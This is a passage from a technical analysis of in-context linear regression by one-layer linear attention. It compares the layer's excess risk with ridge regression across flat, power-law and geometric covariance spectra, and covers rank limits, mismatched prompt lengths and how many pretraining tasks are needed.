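Wu and colleagues state the risk differently, as the minimum for length M plus a penalty for using the wrong Γ, and it is worth checking that the two versions agree. Write hᵢ for the best entry at length M, so that 1/hᵢ = λᵢ + (c + λᵢ)/M. In direction i, their minimum is ψ²hᵢλᵢ(c + λᵢ)/M and their penalty is ψ²(λᵢ²/hᵢ)(gᵢ − hᵢ)². The penalty expands to ψ²λᵢ²gᵢ²/hᵢ − 2ψ²λᵢ²gᵢ + ψ²λᵢ²hᵢ. Its last term and the minimum add up to ψ²λᵢhᵢ(λᵢ + (c + λᵢ)/M), which is just ψ²λᵢ. What is left is

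ψ²λᵢ − 2ψ²λᵢ²gᵢ + ψ²λᵢ³gᵢ² + ψ²gᵢ²λᵢ²(c + λᵢ)/M,

and the first three terms are ψ²λᵢ(1 − gᵢλᵢ)². Setting every gᵢ to zero also returns ψ²tr(H), the error of always predicting zero.

The derivation uses only the variance of the label noise. Wu and colleagues got nearly the same error with uniform noise as with Gaussian noise of the same variance, as the formula implies. Labels that were nonlinear in x (a sigmoid or a square of βᵀx) made the error much worse. The derivation also requires the examples to be independent of the query. *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation* (Li, Rawat and Oymak, 2024) considers isotropic inputs where a retrieval step picks examples that resemble the query, with correlation α of order 1/√d. The layer's error then behaves as if the prompt held α²d + 1 times as many examples.

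### How close the layer comes to ridge

When M = N, the two sums collapse into one:

excess risk = ψ² Σᵢ λᵢqᵢ/(λᵢ + qᵢ), with qᵢ = (c + λᵢ)/N.

This is the error of ridge in one direction, with the resolution threshold increased from σ²/(ψ²N) to qᵢ. The next table uses M = N = 20, σ² = ψ² = 1 and a total variance of 1, so c = 2 and qᵢ is between 0.10 and 0.13. The ridge column comes from the equation for ε.

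| Spectrum | Bias | Variance | Attention layer, total | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, s = 100 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.608·i⁻² | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Geometric | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

For the flat spectrum, every λᵢ is 0.01 and every qᵢ is 0.1005, so the total is 100 × 0.01 × 0.1005/0.1105, or 0.91. The layer matches ridge on this spectrum mostly because neither can learn much about 100 equal directions from 20 examples.

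How far apart can the two get? The term λq/(λ + q) grows more slowly than q itself, and the ridge error is never below the same sum with the lower threshold. The layer's excess risk is therefore at most

1 + ψ²(tr(H) + λ₁)/σ²

times that of ridge, whatever the spectrum and the prompt length. With σ² = ψ² = 1 and total variance 1 the factor is 2 + λ₁, or 2.5 for the geometric spectrum. A constant factor leaves the rates alone, so for all three spectra the layer's error falls with N at the same rate as that of ridge. The factor is only useful while the noise is comparable to the signal, since it grows without limit as σ² goes to zero.

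Wu and colleagues call the layer Bayes-optimal when M is close to N. Their theorem supports this only up to a constant factor, which doesn't approach 1 as prompts get longer. In directions well above the threshold, the layer's error is about c/N, while ridge's is about 1/N, in units where σ² = ψ² = 1. So for a total variance of 1, the ratio of the layer's excess risk to ridge's tends to 2 for the geometric spectrum and 2 + 1/s for a flat one. For a power law it tends to 2^(1−1/a), which is 1.41 at a = 2 and 1.07 at a = 1.1. Slower decay brings this ratio closer to 1 because more of the error then comes from weak directions that neither method has learned.

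This gap is easy to miss in a plot. In the base experiment of Wu and colleagues (d = 100, M = N = 200, geometric spectrum), the formulas give an excess risk of 0.066 for the best layer and 0.037 for ridge. Adding the unavoidable noise brings the total errors to 1.066 and 1.037, which are less than 3% apart. In the experiment, the trained one-step model moved closer to ridge as the number of pretraining tasks rose to 100,000. A three-layer, two-head transformer trained on inputs with λᵢ = i⁻⁴ also approached ridge, but it has more than one layer, so it doesn't test the one-layer formula.

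Li and colleagues tested the formula more directly. They trained one-layer linear attention in 20 dimensions, with isotropic tasks at several noise levels and with correlated task coordinates, and the measured risks matched the theoretical curves. Each point is the best of at least 20 training runs, so the results are stronger evidence for the theoretical optimum than for a typical run reaching it. They also prove that a one-layer version of H3, a state-space model that mixes tokens with convolution instead of attention, has the same minimum risk as linear attention on this data.

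### When Γ has limited rank

Transformers usually project keys and queries into a space smaller than the input. If that space has r dimensions, Γ has rank at most r. Li and colleagues derive the lowest risk under this limit, for symmetric Γ. In the notation used here it is

excess risk = ψ² Σᵢ λᵢ − ψ² Σ_{i≤r} Nλᵢ²/((N+1)λᵢ + c).

Each term of the second sum is the error that the layer removes by learning one direction. The terms increase with λᵢ, so the best Γ keeps the r strongest directions, with the same gᵢ as before, and ignores the rest. Each ignored direction contributes its full signal variance ψ²λᵢ to the error. Ignoring a direction below the threshold adds little error compared with learning it. The increase is ψ²λᵢ²/(λᵢ + qᵢ), which is about a tenth of the already small signal variance when λᵢ is a tenth of qᵢ.

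The rank a layer needs is therefore roughly the number of eigenvalues above c/N. The table gives the excess risk at M = N = 100, with σ² = ψ² = 1.

| Spectrum (total variance 1) | Ridge | Full rank | Rank 20 | Rank 10 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, s = 50 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.608·i⁻² | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.175 | 0.194 |
| Geometric | 0.065 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.122 |

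With either decaying spectrum, a layer does well using ten dimensions out of a hundred or more. The flat spectrum has no weak directions to drop, so each lost rank raises the error by the same amount, and a layer with half the needed rank gets half the benefit. The two decaying spectra differ more at longer prompt lengths. At N = 10,000, about 12 eigenvalues of the geometric spectrum lie above c/N, compared with 55 for the power law.

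Li and colleagues checked their formula on a spectrum that decays even more slowly, using isotropic, noiseless data in 20 dimensions with task variances proportional to 1/i. Theory and experiment overlapped for trained models of rank 1, 5, 10 and 20. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) arrives at the same kind of solution from a simpler model, in which the context amounts to the task vector plus noise of equal variance in every direction. In that model, the best rank-limited layer keeps the top eigenvectors of the prior covariance and shrinks each according to the noise. The two agree because, after the inputs are whitened, the task vector has variance ψ²λᵢ in direction i and the noise in its estimate has variance ψ²(c + λᵢ)/N, which is nearly the same in all directions when no single eigenvalue dominates c.

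In theory, using several heads should relieve the rank limit, because the outputs of linear heads add up, so h heads of rank r can produce a Γ of rank hr. Trained softmax models seem to benefit less from extra heads. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports that multi-head attention fails at in-context regression unless the dimension of each head is close to that of the input. Its experiments replicate the original setup of Garg's group, which used isotropic inputs and therefore a flat spectrum, the case where the formula also predicts that limited rank increases the error the most. I know of no comparable test on a steep spectrum, where much smaller heads should be enough.

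### Softmax attention and several heads

Nearly all the theory for softmax and multi-head attention leaves out the covariance spectrum by assuming isotropic inputs, taking the prompt length to infinity, or reducing the covariance to a single number such as its trace.

The isotropic case is the best understood. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one-layer softmax models and found that when there are two or more heads, they split into a positive and a negative group. The positive group averages the labels with weights proportional to exp(γxₗᵀx), the negative group with weights proportional to exp(−γxₗᵀx), and the model subtracts the second average from the first. For small γ, the exponentials are close to 1 ± γxₗᵀx, so the constant parts cancel, leaving a gradient step on inputs with their prompt average removed.

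For tasks with ψ² = 1/d, He and colleagues derive a step size of 1/(1 + (1 + σ²)d/N). The formula for gᵢ gives the same value apart from an extra 1/N in the denominator. A single softmax head instead learns a kernel average of the labels and does worse. They also bound the error of the multi-head solution relative to the Bayes risk in the limit where d/N approaches a constant. At σ² = 1 and d = N, the bound is 17% above the Bayes risk. It depends only on d/N and σ² because the covariance is isotropic.

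For a general covariance, they trained a two-head model in five dimensions on prompts of 40 examples, and the matrix it learned was closer to the linear layer's damped inverse Γ than to H⁻¹. They conjecture, but do not prove, that Γ is the right limit. If it is, the exact risk formula carries over to multi-head softmax. However, the eigenvalues of their test covariance were all between 1/3 and 3, so the experiment provides little evidence about a spectrum that spans several orders of magnitude.

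Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, prove for every invertible covariance that training a softmax layer on long enough prompts brings its risk arbitrarily close to the Bayes risk. The layer is exactly linear over an infinite prompt of centred Gaussian tokens. In their noiseless setting, the Bayes risk of an infinite prompt is zero for every spectrum, so the limit is the same for all three spectra. They give no rate for how long a prompt has to be, which is where the eigenvalues would matter. In their five-dimensional experiments, linear attention beat softmax at every prompt length, by a margin that narrowed as prompts grew.

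Chen, Zhao and Zou (2024), in *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?*, study tasks in which only a few coordinates of β are non-zero. They argue that the heads of the first layer reweight each input coordinate by its correlation with the label, and that later layers run gradient descent on the reweighted inputs. Their bound for plain gradient descent depends on the covariance only through its trace and falls roughly as √(tr(H)/N), so it is the same for all three spectra at total variance 1. The benefit of reweighting does depend on the shape of the spectrum, and is largest when the variance is spread so evenly that the few relevant coordinates hold only a small part of it. With isotropic inputs, the reweighted method can beat ridge regression because a sparse β does not follow the Gaussian prior under which ridge is optimal.

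Two other analyses make explicit assumptions about eigenvalues. *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning* (2026) bounds the error of a transformer on low-rank linear tasks, assuming the covariance of the transformed inputs has k eigenvalues above a fixed positive level and the rest equal to zero. A flat spectrum satisfies this. A power-law or geometric spectrum does so only if the fixed level drops to the smallest eigenvalue, which shrinks towards zero as dimensions are added. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Test-Time Computing* (2025) comes closest to a rate like the one Wu and colleagues have for one linear layer. It assumes λᵢ = i^(−(r+1)) with r ≥ 0 and bounds the excess risk of transformers that carry out several steps of gradient descent on the prompt. It does not establish that a trained softmax layer would implement this algorithm.

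## When the test prompt is shorter or longer than in pretraining

A pretrained attention layer applies the same preconditioner Γ to prompts of every length, although the best Γ depends on the length. A layer pretrained on prompts of N examples shrinks its estimates by the right amount for N examples, which is too little for shorter prompts and too much for longer ones. On short prompts, the error can be larger than if the layer ignored the prompt.

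For direction i, write q_N = (c + λᵢ)/N and q_M = (c + λᵢ)/M, with c = tr(H) + σ²/ψ². The best entry of Γ is then gᵢ = 1/(λᵢ + q_N), and the two-sum risk formula gives the direction's excess risk as

ψ²λᵢ(q_N² + λᵢq_M)/(λᵢ + q_N)².

The part with q_N² is the bias, and the part with λᵢq_M is the variance.

### The general result

Wu and colleagues prove that, when the signal-to-noise ratio is at most a constant, the average excess risk of the pretrained layer equals, up to constant factors,

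ψ² Σᵢ min(μ_M, λᵢ) + ψ²(μ_M − μ_N)² Σᵢ min(λᵢ/μ_N², 1/λᵢ) · min(λᵢ/μ_M, 1).

Here μ_M and μ_N are the resolution thresholds for M and N examples. The first sum is the error of ridge regression. The second is the extra error from pretraining at a different length from the test prompt, and it is zero when M = N.

When M is far below N, μ_M is far above μ_N and the factor (μ_M − μ_N)² is close to μ_M². What a direction then adds to the second sum, in units of ψ², depends on its eigenvalue:

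- If λᵢ is above μ_M, it adds at most μ_M, which is no more than ridge's own error in that direction.
- If λᵢ lies between μ_N and μ_M, it adds about μ_M. Ridge has an error of only about λᵢ there, which is smaller.
- If λᵢ is below μ_N, it adds μ_M(λᵢ/μ_N)², which falls off quickly as λᵢ shrinks.

Most of the extra error comes from the directions between the two thresholds. The layer fits as many directions as it would with N examples, so Γ barely shrinks the estimates along these ones, but the prompt has only M examples and the estimates are mostly noise.

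### Decaying spectra with short prompts

In a corollary, Wu and colleagues derive the rates when σ², ψ² and tr(H) are of order 1 and M is smaller than N by at least a constant factor.

| Spectrum | Ridge | Attention layer pretrained at N |
|---|---|---|
| Power-law | M^(1/a−1) | N^(1/a)/M |
| Geometric | (log M)/M | (log N)/M |

Both rates in the last column come from counting directions. N examples would resolve about N^(1/a) directions of the power-law spectrum and about log₂N of the geometric spectrum, and each direction adds about 1/M to the layer's error.

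For the power law, the layer's error is about (N/M)^(1/a) times ridge's. When N is fifty times M, that factor is about 2.7 at a = 4, 7 at a = 2 and 35 at a = 1.1. For the geometric spectrum, the factor is only log N/log M, or 2.3 for N = 1,000 and M = 20. The factor is smaller for steeper spectra because fewer eigenvalues fall between the two thresholds.

### Flat spectra can do worse than predicting zero

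In a flat spectrum all s directions have the same eigenvalue, so they all fall between the thresholds together or not at all. The corollary gives the layer's error only for s < M and s > N²/M, where it is of order min(1, s/M), the same as ridge. The proof in the appendix covers the range in between as well:

- For s up to M, the excess risk is of order s/M.
- For s between M and N, it is still of order s/M, but this is now greater than 1.
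- For s above N, it is of order 1 + N²/(sM).

Always predicting zero has an excess risk of 1 here, and ridge never does worse. So once s reaches M, the pretrained layer can do worse than a predictor that ignores the examples. Once s passes N, the layer starts to shrink its estimates, keeping a fraction of about N/s of each. The total noise is then about s · (N/s)²/M = N²/(sM), as in the last case, and it drops to the size of the signal only when s reaches N²/M.

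The next table gives the size of the effect, calculated from the exact formula with N = 1,000, M = 20 and σ² = ψ² = 1, so N²/M = 50,000.

| Number of directions s | Order of the error | Exact excess risk | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 5 | 7.0 | 0.90 |
| 520 | 26 | 12.8 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 3.2 | 1.00 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.00 |

The worst case is s = 520, about N/2. The orders of magnitude are off by a factor of about two in several rows.

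### The three spectra at M = 20

Suppose the same layer, pretrained on prompts of 1,000 examples, is tested on a prompt of 20. For the flat spectrum with s = 100, every λᵢ is 0.01, q_N is 0.00201 and q_M is 0.1005. The layer multiplies each noisy estimate by 0.01/0.01201, or 0.83, while a layer pretrained at length 20 would multiply it by 0.09. The bias of the layer pretrained at length 1,000 is only 0.03, but its variance is 6.97. The same calculation for the other spectra gives the following.

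| Spectrum (total variance 1) | Ridge | Layer pretrained at 20 | Layer pretrained at 1,000 | Test length from which the latter beats predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, s = 100 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 7.0 | about 143 |
| 0.608·i⁻² | 0.28 | 0.36 | 1.39 | about 28 |
| Geometric | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.75 | about 15 |

The layer also does worse than predicting zero on the power-law spectrum at M = 20, and it would on the geometric spectrum at M = 10. The corollary's rates imply this, since N^(1/a)/M and (log N)/M exceed 1 when M is below N^(1/a) and log N, respectively. These ranges are much narrower than for a flat spectrum, where the layer needs more than s examples to do better than predicting zero.

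### How close the lengths have to be

The one-direction formula implies that fitting a direction gives a higher error than ignoring it exactly when q_M is greater than λᵢ + 2q_N. This cannot happen if M is at least N/2, because q_M is then at most 2q_N. So a test prompt at least half as long as the pretraining prompts never gives a higher error than predicting zero, whatever the spectrum and the noise level.

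A similar calculation compares the layer with one pretrained at the right length. Let r = N/M and x = λᵢ/q_N. Some algebra shows that the mismatch multiplies the error in direction i by

1 + ((r − 1)²/r) · x/(1 + x)².

The fraction x/(1 + x)² is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1/4, so the total error is at most (r + 1)²/(4r) times that of a layer pretrained at length M. A mismatch by a factor of 2 raises the error by at most 12.5%, and a factor of 4 raises it by at most 56%. A factor of 10 multiplies the error by at most about 3, and a factor of 50 by at most about 13. The flat spectrum with s = 520 comes very close to the 13-fold limit. The bound stays the same when r is replaced by 1/r, so it also holds for test prompts longer than N.

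### Long prompts and the error floor

The corollary covers only prompts shorter than N. This subsection's rates for longer prompts are derived from the exact formula; Wu and colleagues do not state them.

As M grows, q_M goes to zero and the variance disappears, but the bias remains:

ψ² Σᵢ λᵢq_N²/(λᵢ + q_N)².

No test prompt can bring the error below this value. In a long prompt the average Xᵀy/M is very accurate, but the layer still shrinks each coefficient as if the prompt had only N examples. Ridge has no such limit because its penalty stays fixed while XᵀX grows with the prompt.

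A direction far above the threshold adds about q_N²/λᵢ to the floor, in units of ψ², and one far below it adds about λᵢ. With σ², ψ² and tr(H) of order 1, this gives a different floor for each spectrum:

- **Flat, s below N.** Each of the s directions adds about s/N², for a total of order (s/N)². The variance is of order s/M, so the floor takes over at M of about N²/s.
- **Power law.** Roughly N^(1/a) directions lie near the threshold and add about 1/N each, for a total of order N^(1/a−1). The floor takes over at M of about N.
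- **Geometric.** Only a few directions lie near the threshold, so the total is of order 1/N. The floor takes over at M of about N log N.

The table shows the effect for N = 1,000 and σ² = ψ² = 1.

| Spectrum | Layer, M = 1,000 | Ridge, M = 1,000 | Layer, M = 10,000 | Ridge, M = 10,000 | Layer's floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, s = 100 | 0.167 | 0.099 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| 0.608·i⁻² | 0.055 | 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.012 | 0.027 |
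| Geometric | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

With the constants included, the variance falls to the floor at about 5,000 examples for the flat spectrum, 1,000 for the power law and 5,200 for the geometric spectrum. Compared with M = N, an infinitely long test prompt therefore only halves the layer's error for the power law, but cuts it about sixfold for the other two.

Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of floor for noiseless labels. Their error bound has a term that falls as 1/M and a term that falls as 1/N², and the second remains as M goes to infinity. This 1/N² floor is compatible with the much higher N^(1/a−1) floor of the power law, because the bound also contains the condition number of the covariance, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. For a geometric spectrum in 100 dimensions this ratio is 2⁹⁹, which makes the bound too loose to be useful at any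 realistic N. The 1/N² rate sets in only when q_N is below the smallest eigenvalue. For the power law 0.608·i⁻² in 100 dimensions, with c = 2, this requires N above about 33,000.

### Do longer prompts ever hurt?

For a fixed Γ, a longer test prompt can only lower the error, according to the exact formula. Letey and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a Γ learned from a limited number of pretraining tasks, since the test length changes only one factor in their error formula. However, they cite earlier work by Lu and colleagues showing that a longer pretraining prompt can raise the error.

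Larger models can get worse on longer prompts. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) studies models that read a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows. The models are pretrained on about 1,000 rows per table, and the causal ones, which read the rows in order, start to get worse at 2 to 4 times that length. Plain linear attention degrades moderately, while DeltaNet and gated linear attention, which use more elaborate rules to update their memory, degrade more sharply.

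An error floor cannot explain this, because a floor stops the improvement without reversing it. The paper also rules out a lack of memory, because its frozen DeltaNet predicted well on long tables when given a suitable memory state but did not build that state by itself. Splitting the table into blocks of 3,000 rows and combining the predictions let DeltaNet consistently beat non-causal linear attention. This would not help the layer xᵀΓXᵀy/M, because the average of its predictions over equal blocks is exactly its prediction for the whole prompt.

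Li and colleagues define linear attention without the division by M, so their layer predicts xᵀWXᵀy. This is the same as using Γ = MW, which grows with the prompt. If such a layer is optimal at length N, then at length M it keeps M/N times the fraction of each estimate that it kept at length N. When M is three times N, it overestimates a strong coefficient threefold, and the resulting error is four times that direction's signal variance. Such a layer can therefore fail badly on longer prompts, while its normalised counterpart cannot.

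On shorter prompts, the unnormalised layer gets weak directions right without the division, because the best fraction to keep in them is about λᵢM/c, which is proportional to M. But it shrinks strong directions far too much. In the example with N = 1,000 and M = 20, its excess risk is 0.97 for the flat spectrum, compared with 7.0 with the division, and 0.96 for the geometric spectrum, compared with 0.75 with the division.

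Li and colleagues also trained a single linear-attention model on the average loss over all prompt lengths up to a maximum, and found that H3 generalized better to longer prompts. H3 weights the examples by position with a learned filter. This probably helps because a decaying filter limits the total weight of the examples, so the prediction does not keep growing as the prompt gets longer.

### Which length to pretrain at

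When test lengths vary, the best N depends on which errors matter. If the goal is the lowest average error, the best N is the harmonic mean of the test lengths. This is because the excess risk of a fixed Γ is linear in 1/M, so its average over many lengths equals its value at their harmonic mean. Pretraining on prompts of mixed lengths produces the Γ for the harmonic mean of those lengths, provided the layer divides by the length of each prompt.

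The harmonic mean is close to the shortest lengths. If half of the prompts have 20 examples and half have 1,000, it is 39. The geometric mean, 141, is the better choice for limiting the worst ratio of the error to that of a correctly pretrained layer. It is about seven times the shortest length and a seventh of the longest, so the bound on the mismatch factor is 2.3 at both lengths.

| Pretraining length N | Flat (s = 100), M = 20 | Flat, M = 1,000 | Geometric, M = 20 | Geometric, M = 1,000 |
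|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.143 |
| 39 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.079 |
| 141 | 2.05 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 7.0 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.018 |

For the flat spectrum, no N works well at both lengths. N = 141 limits the ratios but gives twice the error of predicting zero on the short prompts. Keeping N below twice the shortest test length guarantees that the layer never does worse than predicting zero. The choice is easier for the geometric spectrum, where raising N from 20 to 141 increases the error on short prompts by about half but cuts the error on long prompts almost fivefold.

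Current tabular models are pretrained on a mixture of lengths. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes a model trained for 500,000 steps on synthetic datasets of 1,024 samples, then 40,000 steps on datasets of 400 to 10,240 samples, and finally 10,000 steps on datasets of 400 to 60,000 samples. Dataset sizes in the last two stages were drawn log-uniformly. On real datasets with more than 10,000 samples, the model's average rank among the compared methods improved from 14.91 after the first stage to 5.50 after the second and 4.71 after the third. After the first stage, it was no better than XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees.

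A single linear layer would gain much less from that curriculum. The harmonic mean of log-uniform lengths between 400 and 60,000 is about 2,000, so the layer would learn the Γ for 2,000 examples and apply it to a dataset of 60,000. A deep network can adapt its computation to the size of the prompt, which probably explains much of the gain on large datasets.

### Adjusting Γ to the length of the prompt

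Wu and colleagues list varying context length as an open problem on their conference poster. For one linear layer with a known covariance, correcting Γ at test time is a simple partial solution.

The simplest correction multiplies Γ by a single number. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* derives such a number for a simplified form of softmax attention. The attention temperature divides the scores before the softmax, and for isotropic inputs the best temperature is proportional to λ + c/M in the notation used here. A shorter prompt therefore needs a higher temperature, which shrinks the prediction. As M grows, the best temperature approaches a constant.

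Dividing Γ by a single factor fully corrects for the change in prompt length when the spectrum is flat, because every direction needs the same change. In the example with s = 100, N = 1,000 and M = 20, dividing Γ by 9.2 lowers the excess risk from 7.0 to 0.91, exactly the value for a layer pretrained at length 20. The correction helps less for decaying spectra. The best single factor lowers the error from 1.39 to 0.61 for the power law, compared with 0.36 for the right Γ, and from 0.75 to 0.44 for the geometric spectrum, compared with 0.33. No single factor suits every direction in these spectra, because strong directions need almost no extra shrinkage at M = 20 while the weakest need their estimates cut fiftyfold.

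A full correction changes each direction separately. The best preconditioners at the two lengths satisfy

Γ_M⁻¹ = Γ_N⁻¹ + (1/M − 1/N)(cI + H).

The covariance can be computed from the trained Γ_N as H = (NΓ_N⁻¹ − cI)/(N + 1), where c is the variance of the labels divided by ψ². Γ_N and c are therefore enough to compute the right Γ for any prompt length, without measuring the covariance again or training further. In practice Γ_N is trained on a finite number of tasks, and its errors carry over to the corrected Γ. For prompts much longer than N, the correction also magnifies the relative errors in the weak directions, because there it subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

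With an exact Γ_N, the correction removes both the excess error on short prompts and the error floor on long ones. It leaves only the gap between the layer's error and that of ridge regression, which exists even when M = N.

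## How many pretraining tasks each spectrum needs

The formulas so far assume that pretraining has found the best Γ. In practice, Γ is learned from a finite number T of pretraining tasks, and an imperfect Γ adds a pretraining error, which is the risk of the layer after T tasks minus the risk of the best layer. This error adds to the excess risk that even the best layer has.

### Learning Γ is itself a linear regression

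Write r = Xᵀy/N for the average that the layer computes from a prompt. Its prediction is then

ŷ = xᵀΓr = Σᵢⱼ Γᵢⱼ xᵢrⱼ,

so the d² entries of Γ are the coefficients of a linear regression on the d² products xᵢrⱼ. Each pretraining task supplies one example for this regression, and T plays the role that M plays inside a prompt.

Wu and colleagues fit the coefficients by stochastic gradient descent. They start from Γ = 0, draw a new task at every step, and move Γ against the gradient of the squared error on that task:

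Γₜ = Γₜ₋₁ − γₜ(ŷₜ − yₜ)xₜrₜᵀ.

The step size stays at γ₀ for the first T/log T steps and halves after each further block of that length. (The schedule printed in their main text makes the blocks log T steps long, but their proof uses T/log T. With 100,000 tasks, the printed version would halve the step size about every twelve steps and training would stall.)

Along the principal directions, the product xᵢrⱼ has variance λᵢλ̃ⱼ, where

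λ̃ⱼ = ψ²λⱼ(λⱼ + qⱼ), with qⱼ = (c + λⱼ)/N,

is the variance of rⱼ. On average, a step shrinks the error in Γᵢⱼ by the fraction γₜλᵢλ̃ⱼ. Entries that link two strong directions therefore settle quickly, and entries that involve a weak direction may hardly move.

### The bound, and why d² parameters need not mean d² tasks

Theorem 4.1 of Wu and colleagues bounds the pretraining error, up to a constant factor, by the sum of two terms:

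Σᵢ λᵢλ̃ᵢgᵢ² Πₜ(1 − γₜλᵢλ̃ᵢ)² + (ψ²tr(H) + σ²) · D_eff/T_eff,

where gᵢ is the best entry of Γ for direction i, T_eff = T/log T, and

D_eff = Σᵢⱼ min{1, (T_eff γ₀λᵢλ̃ⱼ)²}.

The first term is the optimisation error, the part of the best Γ that gradient descent has not yet reached. It involves only the diagonal entries, because the best Γ is diagonal in these coordinates and training starts from zero. The second term is a variance with the same form as the error of least squares, with the label variance as the noise, T_eff as the number of examples and D_eff as the number of coefficients.

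D_eff is a weighted count of pairs of directions. A pair counts fully if λᵢλ̃ⱼ is above 1/(T_eff γ₀), and a pair far below that threshold counts for almost nothing. Training noise barely moves the parameter entry for a pair far below the threshold away from zero, and any error in that entry has little effect on predictions because xᵢrⱼ is small. If H is the identity and T is large, every pair counts fully, so D_eff is d² and the error is of order d²/T up to logarithms. If the spectrum decays, most pairs count for almost nothing.

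The next table gives the values of both terms in the base setup of Wu and colleagues (d = 100, N = 200, σ² = ψ² = 1, T = 100,000), with the hidden constants set to 1 and γ₀ = 1/(tr(H)·Σⱼλ̃ⱼ). T_eff is about 8,700.

| Spectrum | D_eff, out of 10,000 | Optimisation term | Variance term | Pretraining error at Γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, s = 100 | 7,500 | 0.015 | 1.74 | 0.50 |
| 0.608·i⁻² | 140 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.88 |
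| Geometric | 51 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.93 |

For the geometric spectrum, the layer has 10,000 parameters, but only about 51 count in the bound. The bound's two terms sum to 0.022, well below the best layer's excess risk of 0.066. For the flat spectrum, 100,000 tasks are too few for this step size to be useful, because the bound is higher than the error from leaving Γ at zero.

A smaller step lowers the variance term and raises the optimisation term. Cutting γ₀ to a quarter of its value lowers the total for the flat spectrum from 1.75 to about 0.32. For the geometric spectrum, the tabulated step size is 2.9, but the best of the five values that Wu and colleagues tried was 0.1. At 0.1, the variance term would be 0.005 and the optimisation term 0.055, which gives a higher total than at 2.9. Either the bound understates the error at large steps, or the best step in practice depends on something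 the bound leaves out.

The proof requires γ₀ to be at most 1/(6·8·3⁷), or about 1/105,000, of the value in the table. With steps that small, making much progress on the strongest entry of Γ would take about 4 million tasks in the geometric case. The experiments worked with far larger steps, so this constant is probably an artefact of the proof technique. But because the proof depends on it, the numbers above illustrate the formula and are not guarantees.

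### Rates for the three spectra

Corollary 4.2 gives the bound for σ² = ψ² = tr(H) = 1, with Γ initialized at 0 and the step size used in the table.

| Spectrum | Bound on the pretraining error | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | s²/T_eff | T_eff > s² and N ≤ s ≤ d |
| Power-law | T_eff^(1/a−1) · (1 + N^(−1/a) log T_eff + T_eff^(−1/(2a)) N^(2−1/(2a))) | T_eff far above N³ |
| Geometric | (N² + log² T_eff)/T_eff | T_eff far above N³ |

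In the flat case, this step size makes γ₀λᵢλ̃ⱼ equal to 1/s² for each of the s² pairs, whatever N is. All the pairs start to count at T_eff = s², and after that the error falls as s²/T_eff. The same rate holds when s < N, because the condition N ≤ s only simplifies the optimisation term. When T_eff is below s², the corollary gives N/s + T_eff/s², which grows with the number of tasks until it reaches a value of order 1.

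For the power-law spectrum, the bound at any realistic scale is roughly N·(N/T_eff)^(1−1/(2a)), which comes from the optimisation error. The factor outside the brackets, T_eff^(1/a−1), looks like the rate for ridge regression with T_eff in place of M, but it approximates the bound only when the last term in the brackets is smaller than 1. That requires T_eff to exceed N^(4a−1), which at a = 2 is N⁷, or 1.28 billion for prompts of 20 examples.

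Solving for T_eff shows that a target pretraining error δ takes s²/δ tasks for the flat spectrum and about N²/δ for the geometric one. For the power law, the optimisation part alone requires N(N/δ)^(2a/(2a−1)) tasks, which is N(N/δ)^(4/3) at a = 2. The table uses N = 20 and δ = 0.01, again with constants set to 1 and natural logarithms, and includes every term of each bound.

| Spectrum | T_eff | Pretraining tasks T |
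|---|---|---|
| Flat, s = 50 | 250,000 | 3.8 million |
| Flat, s = 100 | 1,000,000 | 17 million |
| i⁻² | about 1,000,000 | 17 million |
| 2⁻ⁱ | about 52,000 | 700,000 |

The leading power-law term alone would have given T_eff = 10,000, a hundred times too few.

The number of pretraining tasks needed grows with the pretraining prompt length N, as N² for the geometric spectrum and as N^(7/3) for the power-law spectrum with a = 2. This is because longer prompts let the best layer use weaker directions, whose entries in Γ train slowly. The choice of N therefore affects the amount of pretraining needed as well as the errors at different test lengths.

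### Do the conditions hold?

T_eff must be far above N³ so that gradient descent can fit the weakest direction that a layer with N examples should learn. That direction has an eigenvalue of about 1/N, and its γ₀λᵢλ̃ᵢ is of order 1/N³, so fitting it takes more than N³ steps. At N = 200, N³ is 8 million, and since T_eff = T/log T, reaching it takes about 150 million tasks.

Wu and colleagues trained on between 10 and 100,000 tasks. Their largest T_eff was about 8,700, roughly 1/900 of N³, so none of those runs tests the decaying cases of the corollary. The error still fell with more tasks for both the i⁻² and 2⁻ⁱ spectra. At 100,000 tasks, it hardly changed when they varied d from 10 to 100, which is consistent with a D_eff that ignores weak directions. They did not test a flat spectrum, the one case where the theory predicts that the dimension matters.

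Training can still work when the condition fails. Missing the weakest useful directions adds little error, and evaluating Theorem 4.1 directly gave small errors at 100,000 tasks. At T_eff = N³, the corollary's bound is about 1/N for the geometric spectrum and N^(1/a−1) for the power law. Up to a logarithm, these are the best layer's excess risks at M = N, so the corollary covers only the range in which further pretraining hardly improves the total error. For the geometric spectrum with N = 200, it applies only to error targets below 0.005. For looser targets, it is better to evaluate the theorem's two terms.

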